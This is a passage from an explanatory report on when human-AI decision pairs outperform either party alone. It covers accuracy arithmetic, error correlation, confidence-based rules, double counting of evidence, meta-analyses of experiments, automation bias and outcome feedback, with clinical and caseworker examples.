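| Neither right | 5 | 3 |
| Highest possible score from choosing between their answers | 95 | 97 |

If the caseworker and the AI that scores 85 keep every answer they agree on, they get 70 cases right and 5 wrong, with 25 disagreements left to settle. Following the AI on all 25 gives a score of 85, so the pair must settle more than 15 correctly to beat the AI. Tossing a coin would settle 12.5 correctly on average, for a score of 82.5, which is better than the caseworker's score but worse than the AI's.

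No way of choosing between the two answers can score above 95. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves this for any number of people and AI systems, and uses the ceiling as its standard for complementarity. A pair that scored 94 would fail that standard, which seems too strict for an office that only wants to know whether to keep the caseworker involved. Numerical estimates have no such ceiling because, unlike yes-or-no answers, they can be averaged. If a house is worth $300,000 and the two estimates are $280,000 and $330,000, their average of $305,000 is closer than either.

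The person and the AI that scores 95 disagree on only 19 cases, and they must settle more than 17 of those correctly to beat the AI alone. Even settling all 19 correctly would add just 2 points.

The general condition depends on how often the caseworker holds on to her own answer. Let a be the number of cases that only the AI gets right, and b the number that only she gets right. Let k be the share of the b cases in which the final decision follows her, and j the share of the a cases in which it does. The pair then rescues k × b of the AI's mistakes and spoils j × a of its right answers, so it beats the AI when

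k × b > j × a, or equivalently k / j > a / b.

For the pair to beat the AI, the caseworker must be more than a / b times as likely to keep her answer when she is right as when she is wrong. That ratio is 1.5 for the AI that scores 85 and 8.5 for the AI that scores 95. To beat the caseworker as well, the pair needs (1 − j) × a > (1 − k) × b.

Suppose she keeps her own answer in 80% of the cases where only she is right and in 40% of the cases where only the AI is right. With the weaker AI, she corrects 8 mistakes and overrides 6 right answers, and the pair scores 87. If she behaves the same way with the stronger AI, she corrects 1.6 mistakes and overrides 6.8 right answers on average. The pair scores 89.8, about five points less than the AI alone, although her judgement is no worse than before.

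### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues prove the same condition in terms of probabilities. If the person keeps every answer on which she and the AI agree, and the AI is more accurate than she is, the pair outperforms both exactly when she corrects more of the AI's mistakes than she rejects of its right answers. If she is more accurate, the AI must help her correct more mistakes than it causes. When people sometimes abandon an agreed answer, the net harm from doing so reduces the gain.

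They then counted these outcomes in seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five studies used a simulated AI and two used a real one. The last two columns of the table cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | AI mistakes corrected | Right AI answers rejected |
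|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Lesions of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |

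The doctors did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but they outperformed the AI alone only in the first three, where they were slightly more accurate than the AI even without its help. Because the condition is true by arithmetic, the studies can't test it, but they can show what went wrong in the other four.

In the four failures, doctors lost accuracy mostly by relying on the AI too little. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their own answer between 59% and 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues blame the "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts don't show this. When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time, more often than doctors did in the colorectal study (64%) or the colitis study (78%), both of which succeeded.

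A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more right answers for them to reject, so habits that help with a weak AI become harmful with a strong one. The tasks and the doctors also differed between the studies, so comparing the seven results can't show how a stronger AI changes people's behaviour.

### How far the mistakes overlap

Error correlation measures how much the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. If the mistakes of the caseworker and the AI that scores 85 were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 3 of the 100 cases (20% × 15%). They are both wrong on 5, a weak positive correlation of about 0.14. The ceiling would be 100 if they shared no mistakes, but it would fall to 85 if she were also wrong on all 15 of the AI's mistakes, because there would be no case that only she got right.

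Some overlap in errors is normal because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight of 150 primary-care cases, and every physician who answered also got it wrong in seven of those eight. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s with separately written versions of a program, which they had hoped would fail independently. In an experiment with 27 versions, each tested a million times, the versions failed together much more often than expected by chance.

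A positive correlation doesn't rule out a gain, though. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and give the person and the algorithm an average error on each. They assume that the pair's error on a type depends only on those two errors and lies between them, so it is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the person when the pair relies more on her. In one of their invented examples, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and half the records are of each type.

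| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Pair's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The pair does better than the doctor or the algorithm alone because it relies mostly on the algorithm for type 1 and mostly on the doctor for type 2. If the weights were reversed, its error would be 0.80, worse than either alone. If the weights were equal throughout, its error would be 0.625, halfway between the two.

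Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if the pair gives the person the same weight on every type, if neither party's error varies between types, or if one party does at least as well as the other on every type. When the algorithm has the lower average error, the exact condition for a gain is

(H − A) × average weight on the person < Cov(weight, a − h).

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and h and a are their errors on each type. The covariance on the right is large when the pair consistently relies on the person where the algorithm does relatively badly. In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the gain over the algorithm is 0.05.

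The doctor and the algorithm can even both make larger errors on the same type. If the doctor's errors were 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's were 0.53 and 0.47, the same weights would again give 0.45. The gain from combining them depends on how much better one is than the other on each type, and on whether the pair can tell the types apart.

Their model also implies that complementarity leaves at least one type of case no better off than with the doctor alone. If the pair did better than the doctor on every type, the algorithm must also have done better than her on every type, and the pair could not have beaten the algorithm. In the example, the error on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If type 2 consists mainly of older patients, the hospital would be lowering its average error while making more errors on them.

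The result on fixed weights assumes that the pair's error lies between the person's and the model's. This excludes cases like the house prices, where one estimate was too high and the other too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Statistical pooling, such as averaging two estimates, can therefore still produce a gain.

### Why confidence does not settle it

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that when a person and a model disagree, following whichever is more confident can make the pair less accurate than either alone. This can happen even if both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases each puts at 90%. The theorem covers fixed rules that turn the two probabilities into a yes or a no, using nothing else about the case. The only such rules guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate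 party are, in effect, those that always follow the same party.

Fifteen cases are enough to show the problem:

| Number of cases | Person's estimate of "yes" | AI's estimate of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | Yes in all 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | Yes in 2, no in 2 |

The person and the AI each put 10 of the 15 cases at 90% likely to be yes and the other 5 at 40%. Both are calibrated, because for each of them the answer is yes in 9 of the 10 and 2 of the 5. Each alone is right on 12 cases. They disagree on two, and the answer to both is no. Following the more confident party means answering yes to both, so the pair is right on only 11. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% in both disagreements and leads to the same two mistakes. The person's 90% is accurate across all the cases she gives it to, but not across those where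 the AI disagrees with her.

The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. The rule can then always follow that party, because no further information could change the answer. An office could therefore give the AI the decision and let the caseworker overrule it only when the AI's mistake is beyond doubt, as with Meehl's broken leg. The guarantee would not hold if the caseworker were only 95% confident.

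The theorem shows that nobody can know from the two probabilities alone that a rule is safe. It doesn't show that combinations usually fail, because it covers every situation that could arise, including very unlucky ones. Someone with a record of past cases could learn that the answer is no when the two disagree in this way, and would then be right on 13 of the 15. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either a record like this or predictions that are independent of each other, and an office can't assume independence.

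Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a cut-off for how strongly the person's and the model's errors are correlated. Above it, they argue, no rule based on the two answers and the confidence in them can beat the better of the two alone. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, using the photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below the cut-off gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

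The cut-off is doubtful. For two parties with the same accuracy, the formula reduces to accuracy² / (1 − accuracy). This gives 0.5 when both are right half the time, but 3.2 when both are right 80% of the time, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper puts the cut-off at 0.8 in that case, and describes the formula as exact only near chance accuracy. The formula from Steyvers and colleagues also implies that ideally combining two equally good judges brings at least a small gain at any correlation below 1. The test is reasonable evidence that gains shrink as shared mistakes increase, but an office shouldn't reject a system because it fails the cut-off.

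### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse an AI's answer because they don't know what it is based on. Suppose the caseworker thinks there is a 50% chance that a claimant has undeclared income. She then finds a bank record that is four times as likely if he has undeclared income as if he doesn't. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI, which used the same bank record, also reports 80%. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. She has learned nothing new, but she might now stop a payment that she would have continued at 80%.

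Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model around this mistake. They prove that, for squared error and similar measures,

gain over the person alone = value of the AI's new information − cost of the person's misuse of it.

The value of the new information in an AI's answer is how much it would improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already knew what the person knows. The loss from misuse is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of that ideal. If the loss is greater than the value, the AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse, even when the AI is accurate.

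The new information can be worth much more to a person than the AI's accuracy suggests. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the flags are independent, two together raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on a scan, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who sees only the two flags can't tell whether they are independent.

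To work out when double counting matters, Amin and colleagues assume that the person and the AI each draw on a common pool of small clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how reliable she and the AI each are, but treats the AI's answer as independent of her own evidence. The results depend on the strength of the AI's evidence, measured so that doubling it halves the variance of the AI's errors. In the table, the person's own evidence has a strength of 1, as does what everyone knew at the start.

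| Overlap | Advice helps her when the AI's strength is above | The AI does better alone when its strength is above |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 | 2.56 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 85% | Never helps | 1.00 |

If the caseworker already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. If she knows two thirds of it, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and the pair is the best choice only while the AI's strength is between 0.67 and 1.11. If she knows 85% of it, the office does best using the caseworker alone until the AI becomes stronger than she is, and the AI alone after that.

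Amin and colleagues conclude that an improving AI will eventually do better by itself unless people learn to use it better. This holds only if there is enough evidence for the AI to find. If the overlap is one quarter and the office's records contain only twice as much evidence as the caseworker has, the AI will never reach a strength of 2.56. The conclusion also no longer holds if she stops double counting, since a person who made ideal use of the AI's answer would always do at least as well as the AI. New sources of data could make the conclusion more likely to hold, by giving the AI clues that only she used to have.

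This person at least knows how reliable the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* considers someone who doesn't, such as a scientist who can get a model's forecasts for a hundred experiments in minutes but would need years to run them all. She wants a way of using the forecasts that beats ignoring them, however good or bad the model turns out to be within the range she considers plausible. She can have one if the forecasts have at least some minimum relationship with the truth and the model's errors are unrelated or negatively correlated with hers. (A negative correlation means that the model tends to guess too low when she guesses too high.)

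If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × n,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the model's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and n is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. For a better forecaster whose n is 0.1, it must be below 0.05. The more expert the person, the less the model's mistakes can overlap with hers. The comparison here is with the person alone, so even a guaranteed gain might leave the pair behind the AI.

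The same paper measured how closely the errors of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, correlated with people's errors. The correlation was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, and 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. The second figure is hard to interpret because both sets of ForecastBench forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50%. That would give an average squared error of at most 0.25, but people's forecasts averaged 0.51 and the model's 0.45. Something may have skewed both sets of forecasts in the same direction, which would inflate the correlation.

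Changing the instructions to the models turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks. In that case, asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with people's forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary instructions.

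### What a workplace would have to measure

An office can test whether its staff know something that the system doesn't, even if the system is more accurate than they are. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared the physicians with a standard risk score that uses nine facts about each patient. The test pairs patients whose nine facts are nearly the same, then randomly swaps the physicians' decisions within each pair, many times. If the physicians used only those facts, the swapped decisions should fit what the patients turned out to need about as well as the real ones.

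The real decisions fitted clearly better, so the physicians were using information that the score left out, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. The test can't show whether they would use the score well if they saw it. A system that reads the whole medical record might also already have the missing information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* offers a way to estimate how much such information could be worth for a particular decision.

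The test is harder to apply when the staff's actions affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, whose help may change how a student does. If the administrative data can't explain a link between advisers' actions and students' results, the advisers may have special knowledge, but the link doesn't prove it.

To learn whether the pair could beat the AI, the office needs the four counts from the 100-case example. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals collect them before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and reviewers would score both against an agreed standard. The order matters because each can influence the other. In 58 cases from a trial they cite, a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second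 and 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these four counts for its own clinicians and a language model.

They would reject a system if it shared too many mistakes with the clinicians, for example more than 1.2 times as many as chance would produce. In their illustration, 1,000 cases include 80 that only the clinician gets wrong, 60 that only the model gets wrong and 15 that both get wrong. Chance would produce about 7 shared mistakes, so the system fails. Yet the pair would beat the model alone if it settled more than 80 of the 140 disagreements correctly, and it could be right on as many as 985 cases. The rule is also hard to pass. By their own calculation, a pair whose mistakes were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The 60 cases that only the clinician gets right are a better guide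 to what the hospital could gain.

Those counts give the ceiling, but the office also needs k and j, which it can learn only by recording what the caseworker decides after she sees the AI's answer. If answers stand whenever the caseworker and the AI agree, an inspector who can't check every file could check only the disagreements, which are 19 files in every 100 for the AI that scores 95. But 1,000 files would contain only about 20 that the caseworker gets right and the AI gets wrong, so the office would need several thousand files to estimate k precisely. It should also weight the mistakes by the harm they do.

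For each mistake the caseworker corrects, the office should also record how she knew. If she relied on a fact missing from the system's data, her advantage may disappear once the data include it. A new version of the system changes all four counts, so the office would have to measure them again.

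## Can people tell when to follow the advice?

A caseworker who disagrees with an AI system has to judge whether she is right this time. Few workplaces keep records that show how well their staff do this, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments. In a typical experiment, volunteers see a case and an AI's answer before giving their own, and the researchers already know the correct answer.

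### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they started with. These contained 106 experiments and 370 results, since an experiment with several groups or measures produces more than one result.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured time or the size of errors, so the reviewers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), and the result is reduced slightly for small groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

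| Experiments | Results | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI better than the person | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better than the AI | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

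If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the pair would on average score 6.4 points more than the person alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the two. (In the last row the person is the better of the two, so both columns make the same comparison. They differ only because of how the statistical model pools the results, and a separate analysis of those 121 results gives 0.39 for both.)

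The results vary widely around the averages, and almost all of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Among the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone in 140 (44%). A hospital therefore can't conclude from the average that its own combination of people and AI will fail.

The biggest factor was whether the person or the AI was better alone. People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to trust it, as Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. But the same pattern can arise without any difference in judgement. The caseworker who treated both AI systems the same did better than the one that scored 85 but worse than the one that scored 95. A habit of favouring one's own answers helps most on tasks where the person is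 better than the AI.

The difference between deciding and creating is less certain. Combining people and AI worked significantly better for creation tasks, such as writing a text, than for decision tasks, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average effect was not significantly above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing and drawing combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, though many researchers had hoped it would help.

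The estimated gain over the person alone is probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers found signs that experiments showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person and the AI. That comparison slightly understates how well the combination does, because when the person and the AI are closely matched, the one with the higher measured score has often been a little lucky. This could explain only a small part of the combination's shortfall, which was largest where the AI was better than the person.

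### Newer models

Most of the systems in these experiments predate today's models, and many were simple predictors. Results improved over time. Compared with the better of the human or AI alone, the combination's average effect was −0.56 in papers from 2020 and −0.47 in 2021, but 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. The last two averages were not significantly different from zero. The improvement might mean that people and AI were learning to work together, or only that researchers had started to study more promising combinations.

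A newer synthesis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, doesn't continue the trend. It covered only generative AI and drew on almost entirely different studies. AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the averages as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, a person working with AI did better than the person alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

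Only 171 of the results contribute to the second figure, because most experiments with generative AI did not measure how the AI performed alone. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, and the researchers' own checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis excludes work that has not passed peer review, so it probably includes little on the strongest current models. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, have results in the same direction. If newer models outperform people by a wider margin on decision tasks, the earlier results suggest that the losses would be larger.

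The two syntheses differ on the effect of explanations. In the newer one, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answer. But this result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid monitored the instruments better.

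Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

Both findings can be true, because the flight experiment tested whether people check a machine's answer in a particular case, while the forecasting experiments tested whether they will adopt a machine after seeing it go wrong. Neither tendency is fixed, and a small change in wording can affect how far people follow bad advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI that gave bad advice on one type of sample.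 In the first phase, participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples. Those who had read that it was 80% correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read the equivalent statement that it was 20% wrong misclassified 13%. The wording made no apparent difference when the AI's advice was good, so the warning seems to have reduced over-reliance without causing under-reliance.

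Physicians trained in AI can still miss errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 such physicians. Those who received error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. Neither group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed model was worse than no model.

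Knowing the subject may protect people better against wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Persuasive but wrong advice still influenced people with clinical training, but much less than it influenced those without it.

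### Did participants have enough information?

Researchers can call a decision biased only if they know what a good decision would have been. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments did not give participants enough information to make a good decision. Their test is whether a perfectly rational person who understood everything on the screen could have worked out the best answer.

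In a simplified version of one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight. They lose the same amount for booking a delayed flight as for rejecting one that is on time. They know that the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of on-time flights, and it predicts a delay. Whether they should follow the warning depends on how common delays are, which nobody has told them. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, the AI correctly predicts a delay for 8 of them and wrongly predicts one for 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 flights it flags are really delayed, so it is better to ignore the warning and book. If half of all flights are delayed, 40 of the 50 it flags are delayed, so it is better to follow the warning. Two participants who make different guesses about how common delays are can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

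Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The task had a right answer in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about people's failings. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. At least 25 also judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay, for example by paying everyone a flat fee but scoring their accuracy.

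This criticism doesn't change what Vaccaro and colleagues measured. If a pair scored lower than the AI, the AI would have done better alone, whatever the participants knew. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that advice changed people's accuracy. But an experiment that left out essential information can't show that people reason badly about advice, and it may underestimate staff who know from experience how often flights are late or claims are false. It is unclear how many workplaces give their staff this information, and a caseworker who has never learned the system's error rate is in much the same position as the volunteers.

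### An ideal user of the same information

It is fairer to compare people with an ideal user, who has the same information and uses it perfectly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats each disagreement as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, then calculates how well the ideal user would choose.

The caseworker and the AI that scores 85 agree correctly on 70 of 100 files and disagree on 25, of which the AI has 15 right. Suppose 15 of the 25 are ordinary files, and the AI is right on 12 of those. The other 10 involve a hospital stay, and the caseworker is right on 7. An ideal user would follow the AI on the ordinary files and the caseworker on the hospital files, which gives 19 right answers on the 25 disputed files and a total score of 89. Someone who always knew which answer was right would score 95, but the files don't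 contain enough information for anyone to know that.

| Who settles the disagreements | Times they follow the AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the AI | 25 of 25 | 85 |
| The ideal user | 15 of 25 | 89 |
| Someone who follows it on 15 files picked at random | 15 of 25 | 83 |
| Someone who follows it on all the ordinary files and half the hospital files | 20 of 25 | 87 |

The person who picks files at random follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal user does, but loses 6 points by following it on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. The person who also follows it on half the hospital files loses 2 points by relying on it too often, and they call this reliance loss. Telling the second person to trust the AI less would help her, but the first needs to learn which files the AI is good at.

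They applied this method to three published experiments. One of them, like the hotel-review experiment described earlier, asked people to spot fake reviews with help from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Even an ideal user would have gained very little by considering the human answers as well, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity and was a poor test of whether people can combine their judgement with an AI's.

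The second came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who had set the AI to be about as accurate as the participants. On questions from the American law school admission test, a person and the AI together did better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues thought over-reliance had prevented a larger gain. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

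In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to relying on the AI the right amount, but were slightly worse at telling which of its predictions to accept. It therefore seems easier to change how much people trust an AI than to teach them when to trust it.

The main weakness of this method is that researchers have to estimate what the ideal user would know. Guo and colleagues mainly used a generous estimate, which makes the ideal score too high because it lets the ideal user learn from the answers to the questions in the experiment. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar questions together. The ideal user also knows how accurate each party is on each kind of question, which the participants often did not know. Some apparently poor discrimination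 may therefore come from missing information, as Hullman and colleagues would expect.

### Learning from outcomes

People could acquire that information by finding out the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most experiments gave people no chance to do so. They went back to all 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded how each experiment worked. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten papers included feedback, and only three of those examined whether people changed how they used the AI as they gained experience.

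The table shows how the pair compared with the better of the two, again in Hedges' g. The brackets give the range that has a 95% probability under the statistical model.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Berger and colleagues think explanations help when people can check them. Suppose an AI flags a claim as possible fraud and gives the claimant's change of address as the reason. A caseworker who later learns which claims were fraudulent can find out whether a change of address is a good sign of fraud. Without that feedback, the explanation may only make the AI more persuasive. This would explain why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 review.

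The evidence is only suggestive. Only the figure for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Among experiments with explanations, those with feedback differed from those without it by 0.60, but the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback had no clear association with the results. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the 74 papers reports an experiment that gave feedback to only some participants.

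One possible confounder is how close the person and the AI were in accuracy. At least a third of the results with feedback came from the paper by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Such a close match makes complementarity easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the other factors from the 2024 review, and the direction of the result never changed, but those factors included only which party was better, not how close the two were.

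### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Feedback did not prevent mistakes in two experiments with 223 physicians. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked the physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

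The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the number of percentage points by which the drug raised the recovery rate.

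| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and after seeing 60 outcomes they still thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from nearly half of the other patients. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than other physicians did.

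It is less obvious that the physicians should have worked out the truth about the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. A physician who began with some confidence in the labels would have had little reason to abandon it. By following the labels, physicians also limited what they could learn, because they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated for comparison.

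The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and on average both groups recovered at the same rate. That is reasonably good evidence against a drug that supposedly raises recovery by 50 or 70 points. However, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered without comparing them with untreated patients. This is a serious mistake in judging a drug, but people also make it without AI.

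The experiments had no group that saw labels from a human colleague and no group that saw no labels. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that were not described as coming from an AI. The physicians may therefore have been trusting classifications in general rather than AI in particular. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system might be reasonable for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease and assumes that someone has tested the software.

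These results don't contradict the idea that outcome feedback helps, because the physicians received a weaker kind. Someone who labels a photograph "dog" and is then told it shows a cat knows the label was wrong. A physician who sees a treated patient recover doesn't know whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Berger and colleagues likewise expect feedback to help only when it is accurate and prompt, and when the cases contain signs that people can learn from.

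### Asking the AI questions

In most of these experiments the AI gave an answer, and people could only accept or reject it. With a language model, they can also ask for reasons, point out a mistake or break the problem into parts. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

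People working with either model did better than the person or the model alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over working alone, and Llama by 16. People improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

For comparison, they analysed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people received advice but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. This is almost inevitable, since wrong advice that people can't question does little except lead them away from the right answer. Participants achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always choosing whichever party was right. On the law school questions, their advantage over the better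 party also became uncertain once the analysis treated those questions as a small sample of all the questions the researchers might have used.

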